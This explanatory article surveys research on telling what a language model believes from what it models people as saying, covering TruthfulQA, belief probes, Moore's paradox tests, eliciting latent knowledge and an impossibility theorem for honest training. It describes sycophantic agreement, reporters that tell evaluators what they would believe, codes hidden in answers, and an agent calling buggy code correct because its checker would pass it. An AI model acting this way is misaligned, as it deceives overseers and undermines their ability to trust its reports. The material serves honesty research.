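# Distinguishing what a language model believes from what it models people as saying

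## What is the difference between asserting, attributing and believing?

A language model produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, how a text is likely to continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people ask them factual questions. The models learned mostly from human writing, and the people who wrote it were sometimes mistaken, joking, lying or writing a character's lines. To predict this writing well, a model has to predict the errors and lies as well as the facts. A single answer therefore doesn't show whether the model gave it because it is true or because people would say it.

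Researchers have proposed several ways to separate what a language model believes from what it models people as saying. These include labelling text with its source, having the model predict what a particular speaker would say, and treating statements as evidence about facts that nobody observes directly. All of these depend on a distinction that people easily make in conversation between asserting a claim, reporting that someone else holds it, and believing it.

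### One claim in four settings

Take the claim that the Earth is flat. It can turn up in at least four ways:

- as the bare sentence "The Earth is flat", with nothing around it;
- as part of the sentence "Anna says the Earth is flat";
- as a line in a role-play, where a user has asked the model to play Anna, a member of a flat-earth society, and the model produces "The Earth is flat";
- as the model's direct answer when a user asks what shape the Earth is.

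"Anna says the Earth is flat" is true if Anna says so, and its writer makes no claim about the Earth's shape. The claim that the Earth is flat is *attributed content* here, which means the model represents it as said or believed by someone, without endorsing it. The role-played line is also attributed content, even without "Anna says", because the user set up the game and knows whose view the line expresses. The direct answer doesn't attribute the claim to anyone else, and the user will treat it as information. This makes it *asserted content*, a claim that a model puts forward as true in its own answer. The bare sentence could be either, or neither (it might come from a spelling exercise), and only the context can show which.

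A *speaker* is whoever or whatever a statement is attributed to, such as a person, character, institution or document. A *persona* is a character that a model writes as, with its own style and views.

Real text does not always mark which claims are attributed and which are asserted. In "Anna says the Earth is flat. A wall of ice runs round the edge," the second sentence is presumably still Anna's claim, but no word attributes it to her. A summary that keeps only that sentence turns an attribution into an assertion.

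Williams and Bayne (2024) point out in *Chatting with Bots* that critics of chatbots already rely on this distinction. People complain of "hallucination" when a chatbot presents a falsehood as fact, but not when it writes a short story that a user asked for. Williams and Bayne also note that listeners normally expect someone who asserts something to defend it against reasonable challenge, give reasons for it, avoid contradicting it a moment later, and retract it if it turns out to be unsupported. These expectations offer a practical way to tell an assertion from a line in a role-play. If a model says the Earth is flat during a role-play, and the user then steps out of it and asks for the Earth's real shape, the model can answer "round" without retracting anything. It would have to retract "flat" if it had given that as its direct answer.

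### How training mixes truth with what people say

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example prompt "New Orleans is in". The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, passes these lists through a series of computations called layers, and produces a probability for every token that might come next. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. To write a longer text, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again.

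In *pre-training*, the first phase of training, the model receives the start of a real passage and predicts the next token. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal settings to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token.

This penalty is lowest when a model reproduces writers' errors at the rate they make them. Suppose the words "If you smash a mirror, you will have" occur 100 times in the training text, followed 60 times by "seven years of bad luck" and 40 times by "to sweep up the glass". If the model gives the first continuation probability *p* and the second 1 − *p*, its average penalty is −0.6 log *p* − 0.4 log (1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* is 0.6. Lowering *p* to 0.1 because the superstition is false would raise the average penalty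 from about 0.67 to about 1.42.

A model also reduces the same penalty by tracking who is writing. It should predict that the Earth is described as round in a physics textbook but flat in a flat-earth pamphlet. Pre-training therefore favors learning both the facts and who gets them wrong, but it includes no step that trains the model to answer a plain question with the facts rather than the usual answer.

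*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls the resulting mistakes *imitative falsehoods*, meaning false answers that are highly likely given the training text. It contrasts them with ordinary failures to learn, such as when GPT-3 was asked for 1241 × 123 and answered 14812, which no body of text makes likely. Better learning should fix mistakes in multiplication but make imitative falsehoods more frequent.

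A second phase, *fine-tuning*, trains the model further on chosen examples or on feedback. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model generates several answers to one prompt, people rate them, and training shifts the model towards the kind of answer they rated highly. Usually a second model learns to predict the ratings and does some of the rating itself. A model fresh from pre-training has no settled voice and will continue a flat-earther's blog as a flat-earther would. After fine-tuning, it answers questions in the fairly constant persona of a helpful assistant, though it can still write in other voices when a user asks. Williams and Bayne report an argument by Butlin and Viebahn that fine-tuning changes the function of the text. The output of a merely pre-trained model may have no function beyond being statistically probable, while a model tuned for correctness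 may acquire the function of producing true sentences. On this view, a model's output properly has asserted content only after fine-tuning.

Training on ratings also distorts what models assert. Herrmann and Levinstein remark that these methods make models better at "telling users what they want to hear". A model shows *factual sycophancy* when it endorses a false claim because the user appears to believe it, though it would otherwise reject the claim. For example, a model may answer "round" when asked neutrally about the Earth's shape, but agree that the Earth is flat when a user says she is sure it is. It then asserts a claim that it should have attributed to her.

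### TruthfulQA, then and since

Lin and colleagues built TruthfulQA to test for imitative falsehoods. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, each of which some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. They wrote a first batch, tried it on the largest GPT-3 and dropped the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They used that experience to write another 380, which they did not filter. They judged answers by literal truth about the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities", which holds only within astrology, counts as false. Several of GPT-3's wrong answers likewise held only within a belief system or a story. Asked what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, it gave the Three Laws of Robotics, which are correct for Isaac Asimov's stories.

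An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" counted. The best model was still truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. The rates for answers that were both true and informative were 21% and 87%. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family. For example, when the question was what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model's answer was only that you smash a mirror, while the largest model's answer was that you will have seven years of bad luck.

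Lin and colleagues tested whether the phrasing of the questions caused that trend, since the questions were picked to trip up a large model and might have exploited some quirk of wording. They tried ordinary trivia questions with the same syntax, and the larger models did better on those. The phrasing therefore didn't cause the trend, and imitation is the more likely explanation.

That result no longer holds. In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025), the benchmark's makers reported that the most capable models now scored highest, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest they tested, was probably close to human level. Scores appeared to rise with size even without fine-tuning. Fine-tuned models still did substantially better than equally capable models without it, which suggests that fine-tuning pushes models from the usual answer towards the true one.

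*Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on TruthfulQA's original multiple-choice version with the question hidden. Many of the wrong options were paraphrases of one another, so a test-taker could look for the odd one out. The test's makers replaced that version with one that offers a single true and a single false answer. They found that nearly all models scored higher on the new format, which makes it unlikely that those models had been using the trick.

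Another shortcut remained after the change. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a basic classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. Without seeing the questions, it picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. Namjoo and colleagues grant that "no" is often the right reply to a question built on a misconception. They object to using such a set as a general measure of truthfulness, and they released a pruned version of 476 pairs on which their classifier does little better than chance. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence of a separate problem, contamination, in which test items end up in training data.

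Much of the tracking of factuality now relies on other tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a leaderboard that counts fabrications in summaries of news articles, and AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 knowledge questions that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. Hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience ranged from 22% to 94% across 26 models. These tests measure fabrication and overconfidence but do not single out errors copied from people, so TruthfulQA remains the clearest demonstration that models copy such errors, although a high score on it today is weak evidence of anything.

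### What "belief" can mean for a model

People can assert things they do not believe, and a model's answer about a claim may likewise not match how the model uses that claim elsewhere. "Model belief" is shorthand for what a model consistently treats as true, judging by its answers to differently worded questions, its responses when challenged, its reasoning that depends on the claim, and measurements of its internal workings. The term does not imply that the model is conscious.

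On one view, a system has beliefs if supposing that it does predicts its behaviour well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026) start from this view in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. For each case, the model answered 16 prompts. Some asked for a probability, some for a yes-or-no decision, and some for a choice about a bet at stated odds. They then assumed that all 16 answers depended on a single unobserved number *z* between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no decision, the log-odds of "yes" had to be a linear function of the log-odds of *z*. This tight restriction matters because a flexible enough formula could encode any behaviour in one number.

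Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the outcomes correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, so belief in this sense seems to come with capability. The study doesn't establish what *z* represents, because a model that answered all 16 prompts by estimating what a competent doctor would say would look equally consistent. It also isn't obvious whether the belief belongs to the underlying model, a single conversation or a persona. Smolin and Wilder found that *z* shifts as a model reasons, so two conversations with the same model can end with different values of *z*.

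The other way is to look inside the model. A model's *activations* are the lists of numbers it computes between prompt and prediction. A *probe* is a small separate classifier that takes only the activations as input, not the text, and tries to predict something from them. The most common kind is linear. It multiplies the activations *h* by a list of weights *θ* and adds a constant *β*, giving the score *h·θ* + *β* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025, *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*). The weights define a direction in the space of activations. Researchers find them by training on sentences already labelled true or false, and the result is a *truth probe*.

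A probe can sort true sentences from false ones without finding a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions that a candidate for belief should meet, and each can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires the reading to be mostly right where the model ought to know the answer, such as true for "Paris is the capital of France" and false for "Penguins can fly". A reading can easily meet this requirement by accident. In earlier work, the two authors tested a probe that had scored over 80% on sentences without negations. Its accuracy fell to between 40 and 60% on common facts when negated sentences were included.

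*Coherence* requires that readings be logically consistent and stay the same when a sentence is reworded. A model that registers "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" as true should also register their conjunction as true, and "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can check coherence without knowing which sentences are true, but many things other than belief are also coherent.

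*Uniformity* requires that one method of reading beliefs work across subjects, so a probe trained on the locations of cities should also work on the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence that current models don't meet this requirement. In experiments by Marks and Tegmark, the direction for truth differed between positively and negatively phrased statements about cities.

*Use* is the requirement that the model rely on the representation when it produces text. In an imagined test, a model is asked whether someone leaving the house in the rain should take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and it recommends the umbrella. An experimenter then alters the model's activations so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, the representation was functioning as a belief.

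Accuracy and coherence are the weak conditions for telling belief from attribution. Herrmann and Levinstein note that "believed by most Westerners" coincides with "true" on nearly any set of settled facts and is coherent enough to pass the logical checks. A probe could therefore meet both conditions while tracking public opinion. Only claims that most people get wrong can separate truth from public opinion.

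### The case against belief talk

Some researchers think it is a mistake to apply any of these terms to language models. Murray Shanahan has argued that a bare language model knows nothing, because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it achieves that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them reproduce. The reply is sound, but it shows only that models could have beliefs.

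In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that models' outputs mean nothing and so assert nothing. When someone asserts that a bat is stuck in the window, the speaker's intention determines whether "bat" means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that all words are open to many interpretations, so there is no fact about what a string of words means without intentions and related attitudes, which they argue models lack.

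A person who overhears the remark and reports that "someone said a bat is stuck in the window" may not know which bat was meant, and the report then means whatever the original speaker meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this for human reporters, though they think it is rare. They reject the broader reply that models borrow meaning by deferring to human usage, but they allow that readers can gain true beliefs, even knowledge, from a model's output. Readers still need to know whether that output reflects the truth or what people tend to say.

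Williams and Bayne take a middle position, proposing that chatbots "proto-assert", a category they base on how assertion develops. They give weight to four objections to the view that chatbots assert things: chatbots do not understand their words, lack beliefs and intentions, do not reason about their listeners' minds, and are not subject to the norms of assertion. For the last objection, they cite Butlin and Viebahn's argument that an asserter must have something to lose when its credibility falls, and a thermometer with a complaints button does not. On the other side of the debate, *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that two standard strategies for debunking claims that language models have minds fall short, largely because they assume what they set out to prove.

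We can ask whether a model handles "Anna says p" differently from "p" without first resolving any of this. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may not meet their criteria, and that talk of belief would then be of little help. The sceptics' arguments do show that a fluent first-person answer is not proof of an underlying belief.

### Moore's paradox as a test

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Such a sentence can be true, because it can rain without the speaker believing it. It is normal to say that it is raining but Anna doesn't believe it, yet absurd to say the same about oneself. The usual explanation is that asserting something presents the speaker as believing it, and the second half of the sentence denies that belief.

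Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested Moore's paradox on 12 models, eleven open-weight ones and Claude Haiku 5.5. They hand-picked 200 simple propositions from candidates generated by a language model and put each into three sentences: a Moorean one ("The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that"), a harmless one ending "but that's okay", and a flat contradiction. The models judged whether a woman called Robin makes sense when she sincerely says each sentence. Overall, they ranked the harmless sentence highest, the Moorean one next and the contradiction last, as people do. Rewording the Moorean sentence did not make it more acceptable.

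Changing the situation raised acceptance. In another version, a teacher asks Robin to read a line aloud from her worksheet and add a comment of her own. Robin reads "The side gate is closed" and adds that she doesn't believe it. Acceptance rose by 53 percentage points on average when the models reasoned before answering and by 40 when they did not. The harmless sentence gained only 6 and 15 points, respectively. Although the words were the same, the models' judgements changed with whether Robin was asserting them or reading them out, which is the difference between asserted and attributed content.

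Zheng and colleagues then tested what models expect a speaker to assert. They described Robin's evidence, her beliefs and what she was doing in 12 situations, and had each model rate how likely she was to say each of four sentences. Two norms of assertion give different answers when her evidence and beliefs conflict, as when she has seen the engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but cannot bring herself to believe it. One norm permits her to say whatever her evidence justifies, including that the skywalk is safe, while the other permits her to say only what she believes. Most models' ratings fitted the belief norm, predicting that Robin would say the skywalk is *not* safe, despite her evidence. The ratings from one family, K2, fitted both norms equally well when it reasoned. These ratings concern Robin, however, and don't show whether a model's own answers follow the same norm.

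The same models did less well as listeners. A listener who understands speakers should infer the situation from what a speaker would say in it. In the standard formula, the probability that Robin is in situation *s*, given that she said the Moorean sentence *M*, is proportional to *P*(*s*) × *S*(*M* | *s*), where *P*(*s*) is how common the situation is and *S*(*M* | *s*) is how likely a speaker in it is to say *M*. If the speaker would never say *M* in *s*, the product is zero, so the listener should rule out *s*. When Zheng and colleagues asked the models to act as listeners, the models often named situations in which, by their own earlier ratings, Robin would not have said the sentence. With reasoning, this happened in 27 to 58% of the ruled-out situations, depending on the model family, and it happened less often without reasoning.

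The written reasoning suggests why. When the sentence came without context, about 70% of the traces invoked a rule, often Moore's paradox by name, and answered "no" without further reasoning. None reasoned from Robin's evidence and belief to what she could properly assert. Traces are an uncertain guide to what a model computes, and Zheng and colleagues treat them only as further behaviour. They add that larger commercial models may differ. But the mismatch between speaker and listener does not depend on the traces. These models can state what an assertion requires of the person making it, but they do not reliably use this to work out what that person believes.

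## Can feedback teach a model to report what it believes rather than what people would say?

The simplest way to get a model to report what it believes is to reward it for true answers, but the people giving feedback can only reward answers that look true to them. The model may therefore learn to predict what a human would conclude and to present that as fact.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave this problem its standard form and its name, abbreviated ELK. *Latent knowledge* is information that a model uses in its calculations but doesn't reveal in its output.

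### The diamond and the camera

Christiano and colleagues imagine a vault that holds a diamond and has a camera and many devices for stopping robbers. The devices are too complicated for people to operate, so an AI operates them. Part of the AI is a *predictor*, which uses recent footage and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the AI searches for actions that lead to footage they would rate highly.

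Some of those actions protect the diamond, but others let a robber take it while the camera keeps showing a picture of it, and people would rate that footage just as highly. The predictor's calculations must differ between the two cases, because it could hardly predict what a tampered camera will show without representing the tampering somehow. In this sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone, but it outputs only a video that shows the diamond still there.

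More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than an AI finds ways around them. They would rather ask the AI whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They add a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. People train it on cases simple enough that they know the answer, and hope it will answer just as honestly when they can't check.

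### Why an honest and a dishonest reporter earn the same reward

To work out what this training might produce, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the humans both reason with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram whose nodes stand for facts about the world and whose arrows show which facts depend on which. For example, "the camera shows a diamond" depends on "the diamond is in the room" and "there is a screen in front of the camera". If you know the values of some nodes, you can calculate the probabilities of the others. Real models are more complicated, but Christiano and colleagues argue that a dependable method should at least work in this simple case.

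The two networks may have different nodes. The predictor's nodes might record what is at each point in space, while the human's network has a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag".

The *honest reporter*, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, uses everything the predictor has inferred. It searches the points in space for the diamond, sets the human node to the matching value, and answers from that. The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor. It runs the human network on them to calculate what a person watching would conclude, and reports that conclusion.

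Here is how each would answer the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?":

| What happens | What the camera shows | Human's answer | Honest reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the robber | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| The robber holds up a crude photograph and takes the diamond | A crude photograph | No | No | No |
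| The robber feeds the camera a perfect fake and takes the diamond | The diamond | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

Training uses only cases like the top three rows, where people can tell what happened. Both reporters get full marks on these cases, so adding more of them won't separate the two. Adding cases like the bottom row would favor the human simulator, because the human's label is wrong there and the simulator copies it. The same is true of any human error that a model can predict.

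Christiano and colleagues think that label errors are the easier part of the problem. Trainers could penalise only answers that a person is confident are wrong, have another AI point out how the person might be mistaken, and recheck the few examples that influence the reporter most. But even if the labels were perfect, both reporters would fit them equally well.

### Asking people who know more

Christiano and colleagues test each proposed solution by looking for a conceivable case in which it would still produce the human simulator. They reject a proposal if they find even one such case, because they want a method that works however capable AI becomes. Their counterexamples therefore show that a proposal could fail, but not how likely it is to fail.

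One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool a human observer, and then label the footage herself. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a human could find. The operator knows she used flaw 9, but the observer may think to check only flaws 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates this observer will get some answers wrong. But a reporter that simulates an observer who checks all hundred will still get every answer right. That reporter would fail later, when the AI exploits some fact about transistors that no human knows.

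AI assistants could teach people more about the world so they could label harder cases. But automatic training may pick up some knowledge far more efficiently than any process people can follow, which would leave the vault's AI ahead of even well-assisted humans. People could also adopt whichever network predicts the footage best, but that network might contain no node for "diamond", in which case they couldn't use it to answer the question.

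Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers two further hopes. The first is that an AI could help design extra sensors or experiments to expose tampering. The second is that hidden tampering resembles visible tampering closely enough for a model to learn from the visible kind. Its author expected both to have counterexamples.

### Penalising the human simulator

If two reporters earn the same reward, a small penalty on something other than their answers could break the tie. Christiano and colleagues considered several such penalties, all based on how a reporter calculates its answers.

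**Complexity.** A penalty on complexity might favour the honest reporter, which needs only to translate a few concepts, over the human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the translation gets longer as the predictor's network grows, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. If the predictor works with atoms or fields, translating them into "diamond" could be more complex than modelling human reasoning.

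Another proposal is to penalize the reporter for computation time. The simulator has to reason through the scene as a human would for every question, whereas the honest reporter can look up what the predictor has already worked out. This advantage disappears if the human reasoning is easy in the training cases and the predictor's network is so large that looking things up is slow. Christiano and colleagues found this proposal more promising than those they had considered before it, because well-chosen hard cases might make simulation too slow.

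The predictor has to work out where the diamond is before it can predict what the camera will show, so penalising a reporter for using later results, such as the finished video, should favour the honest reporter. The counterexample is a robber who tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once he has tampered with it, people are certain to think the diamond is safe, but he may or may not steal it. A reporter that says "safe" as soon as either the diamond's safety or people's belief in it is certain will finish sooner than an honest one, so the penalty will favour the wrong reporter.

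**Working with other predictors.** The simulator needs only footage and actions, so it would work with almost any predictor, whereas a translation works only with the predictor it was made for. Trainers could therefore penalise reporters that work with many predictors. A simulator could escape the penalty by giving nonsense answers whenever it detects that it is attached to a predictor other than the expected one.

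A human simulator, which reports what a person would believe, can give answers that look fine one at a time but are inconsistent across many cases. Suppose that an innocent-looking action, X, is the first step in corrupting the camera. When X occurs, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to the vault stopping the robber. A person who doesn't understand X would assign 1% to both. The camera will show a safe diamond about half the time, and in those cases the simulator, like the person, assigns equal probability to tampering and a successful defence. Across all cases with X, it therefore gives each a probability of about 25%, and both together only 0.5%. If the two were independent, they would occur together about 6% of the time. The honest reporter, which reports the predictor's own probabilities, gives 49%, 1% and 0.5%, as expected under independence. The strong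 negative correlation in the simulator's answers is therefore a sign that they come from human inference and not from the predictor.

A dishonest reporter could look for such correlations and adjust its answers to hide them. To do this with little computation, it would need a model of the world better than the human one but much smaller than the predictor's. Christiano and colleagues say their argument is far from conclusive, and that some consistency check may still give honesty a large advantage.

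The Alignment Research Center, which had published the report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), then ran a contest for new ideas and received 197 proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, most explored approaches the center had already considered, but for some it had to find new counterexamples. One proposal was to reward a reporter when a second AI can use its answers, for instance to reconstruct the predictor's internal state. The reporter could cheat by hiding a code in its phrasing, or in invented details about things nobody can observe, such as the far side of the moon.

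Another proposal was to penalise answers that change abruptly between similar situations. Suppose a robber puts up a fake screen in one second, then in half a second, and so on, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. The human simulator's answer jumps from "stolen" to "safe" on the tenth attempt, although that attempt hardly differs from the ninth. To penalise such jumps, trainers would have to use the predictor's internal state to measure how similar two situations are. But a predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where adding the word "not" barely changes the text but can reverse its meaning.

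None of this proves that penalties fail in real models. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

### Friedl's impossibility theorem

The contest dealt with proposals one family at a time, while Friedl's 2026 theorem covers every method that trains a model only by giving feedback on its behaviour.

The proof uses *causal influence diagrams*, which are Bayesian networks with added decision nodes for the agent's choices and utility nodes for its rewards. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent can observe before choosing, and arrows into a utility node show what the reward depends on.

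Suppose an AI checks computer code. Whether the code is correct is a fact *Y*. The AI reads the code and gives an answer *D*. A human engineer also reads it and reaches a verdict *E*. The AI gets a reward of 1 if *D* matches *E* and 0 otherwise.

Friedl's framework uses one diagram for the world as it is and another for the world as the agent represents it. An answer is *truthful* if it matches the fact, so *D* = *Y*. It is *honest* if it is the agent's own best guess. If *o* is what the agent observes and *P* is the probability in the agent's own diagram, the answer *y* is honest when

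*P*(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ *P*(*Y* = *y*′ | *o*) for every possible answer *y*′.

A football referee who repeats a linesman's mistaken offside call and one who overrules a correct call because of a mistaken belief that the linesmen have taken bribes are both honest but not truthful. The definition concerns only the agent's best guesses, not its confidence in them.

#### When feedback rewards honesty

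Suppose an infallible check gives a reward of 1 for each true answer. The agent then expects a reward of *P*(*Y* = *y* | *o*) for answering *y*. This is highest for the answer it thinks most probable, which is the honest one. With correct feedback, an agent therefore maximizes its expected reward by answering honestly, even if its beliefs are mistaken.

Honesty and truthfulness also converge as agents become more capable. If an agent's observations are enough to determine the answer, then above some level of capability its best guesses are always right, so its honest answers are exactly the true ones. This result holds for almost all diagrams in which the agent makes one decision that affects only its reward.

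When the reward comes from the engineer instead, the expected reward for *y* is *P*(*E* = *y* | *o*), so the best policy is to predict the engineer's verdict. Random mistakes need not change which answer is best. If the engineer gets a random 10% of cases wrong, the answer that is most likely true is still the one the engineer is most likely to give. But if the engineer always misses a certain type of bug, an agent that has learned this gets more reward by calling the faulty code correct. Friedl's framework yields a proof that when the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that does as well as possible in training is dishonest.

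#### When feedback is perfect

The impossibility theorem concerns the more favourable case in which the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. The proof runs as follows:

1. During training, the engineer's verdict always matches the truth. The goal "match the truth" and the goal "match the engineer" therefore favour exactly the same answers.
2. There is a possible agent that represents the world correctly and whose goal is to match the engineer everywhere. In training it earns as much as an honest agent.
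3. A training method that has no other ground for choosing between agents with perfect scores may produce this one.
4. After training, the agent meets code with a bug too subtle for the engineer. It represents the code as faulty, predicts that the engineer would pass it, and answers "correct".

So no such method is certain to produce an honest agent, even when all the feedback is correct. The agent in step 2 is a more general version of the human simulator, since the evaluator could also be a machine. The proof assumes that the agent and developers describe the world with the same variables, so the problem arises even without the mismatch between human and machine concepts that worried Christiano and colleagues.

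### What the theorem leaves open

The proof depends most on step 3, which assumes that the training method is *indifferent* between agents that do equally well in training, meaning that it might produce any of them for all the developers know. Real training methods are more likely to produce some agents than others. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and for a model that already represents whether code works, "say whether the code works" may be simpler than "say what this engineer would think". The theorem gives no probabilities, so it is compatible with training that produces an honest model 999 times in 1,000 or almost never.

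Some evidence suggests that training can favour true answers over the evaluator's mistaken ones. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Burns and colleagues in which a strong model learned from a weaker model's labels. The strong model avoided some of the weaker model's errors without seeing the right answers, but it copied others. Harris and colleagues suggest that it copies an error when a simple rule, such as agreeing with the user, explains much of the feedback.

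The theorem also applies only if the evaluator would be wrong in some situation, so it is no obstacle where people can check every kind of question the model will face.

The theorem also doesn't cover methods that use more than behaviour, such as the penalties on how a reporter calculates and unsupervised probing, which looks for truth in a model's activations without human labels. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding the normal reason that the diamond appears on camera and checking whether that reason still applies under a new plan. Ordinarily the diamond looks the same from one moment to the next because its atoms are stable. If a robber swaps it for an atom-for-atom replica, the footage is identical, but the normal reason no longer explains it. This proposal avoids translating the model's knowledge into human terms, but it requires a way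 to identify reasons inside a model.

Developers can also change the training data. The Scientist AI proposal separates records of what people said from established facts. Harris and colleagues made a smaller change by telling the model how reliable its evaluator was. If a model is going to simulate its evaluator, developers can ask it to simulate one that makes no mistakes, and its answers should then be honest.

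Harris and colleagues trained a small open-weight model to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. When the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and *s* for agreeing, where *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5, so agreeing earned a higher reward whenever *s* was above 1. Each prompt included a label for how suggestible the evaluator was. At test time, the label described an evaluator with no suggestibility, a level absent from training. The model then endorsed 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% after training without labels and 47.6% when the labels were shuffled.

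In six of the nine training runs behind that average, the model learned to follow the label. In the other three, it stayed about as sycophantic as the original model. The task was also an easy version of the problem. Whenever *s* was below 1, the feedback favoured the truth and the label indicated this, so the model only had to extend a pattern it had already seen. With a label for an evaluator wiser than any human, the model would have to generalise much further from what it had seen.

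In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted writing with labels that named the slant, then asked it for unbiased writing. It was even-handed on 64.8% of test pairs, compared with 49.8% when trained without the labels. Before this training, the model scored 82.0%, so the labels offset only part of the damage from the slanted data.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) tries to draw out latent knowledge by training an honest persona that reviews the main model's work. Most of its measurements come from one model that Anthropic built with a known flaw. The persona sometimes wrote an accurate review and then gave the wrong pass-or-fail verdict. Users could also still manipulate the persona by targeting it directly.

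## How can statements be treated as evidence about hidden facts?

When a model is trained only on feedback, someone must judge its answers, and the model can learn to predict the judge's verdicts instead of the truth. Another approach starts from what people have written. It treats the truth of a claim as a *latent variable*, a quantity that nobody observes directly but can be inferred from its effects, and it counts people's statements among those effects.

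*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI that would treat the statements in its training text as evidence about hidden facts. If X appears in the text, then "someone wrote X" is true whether or not X is. The truth of X is one possible cause of someone writing it, and the writer's intentions are another. Bengio and colleagues want the system to discover these other causes for itself, so that it can estimate the probability that X is true as well as the probability that people would say X.

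### From statements to a probability

Suppose that *n* speakers have each asserted or denied X. The model needs five quantities:

- *T* is the hidden truth value, which is 1 if X is true and 0 if it is false.
- *p* is the prior probability that *T* = 1, before anyone has spoken.
- *y*ᵢ is what speaker *i* said, either "X" or "not X".
- *r*ᵢ is speaker *i*'s reliability, meaning how likely they are to have the facts right.
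- *m*ᵢ is speaker *i*'s motive, meaning whatever makes them more or less willing to say what they believe.

The *likelihood* *L*(*t*) is the probability that these speakers would say these things if *T* had the value *t*:

*L*(*t*) = *P*(*y*₁ | *t*, *r*₁, *m*₁) × … × *P*(*y*ₙ | *t*, *r*ₙ, *m*ₙ)

Multiplying the terms is correct only if the speakers err independently. Bayes' rule then gives the *posterior*, the probability of X after hearing everyone:

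*P*(*T* = 1 | *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ) = *p* *L*(1) / [*p* *L*(1) + (1 − *p*) *L*(0)]

The arithmetic is easier with odds. Each statement multiplies the prior odds of X, *p*/(1 − *p*), by how many times more likely the speaker was to make it if X is true than if X is false.

A speaker's motives affect how much a statement should shift the odds of a claim. If a manufacturer calls its product safe 99% of the time when it is safe and 90% of the time when it isn't, its assurance multiplies the odds of safety by only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. When the product is safe, the manufacturer would call it unsafe 1% of the time, and when it isn't, 10% of the time, so that admission would divide the odds of safety by ten.

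A speaker can also be well informed and dishonest. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao et al., 2015) notes that a source's "reliability" in these models can mean the probability that it states the truth, that it both knows and tells the truth, or only that it intends to tell the truth. If a speaker forms the right belief with probability *k* and states their belief with probability *h*, a yes-or-no statement from them is true with probability *kh* + (1 − *k*)(1 − *h*). Someone who is right 90% of the time and always lies makes true statements 10% of the time. A listener who knew this could believe the opposite of each statement and learn as much as from an equally well-informed honest speaker.

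### A case where the majority is probably wrong

Suppose X is initially as likely to be true as false, and each source has a single accuracy rate for all its statements. Source A, which is right 90% of the time, says X is true. Sources B and C, which are each right 60% of the time, say it is false.

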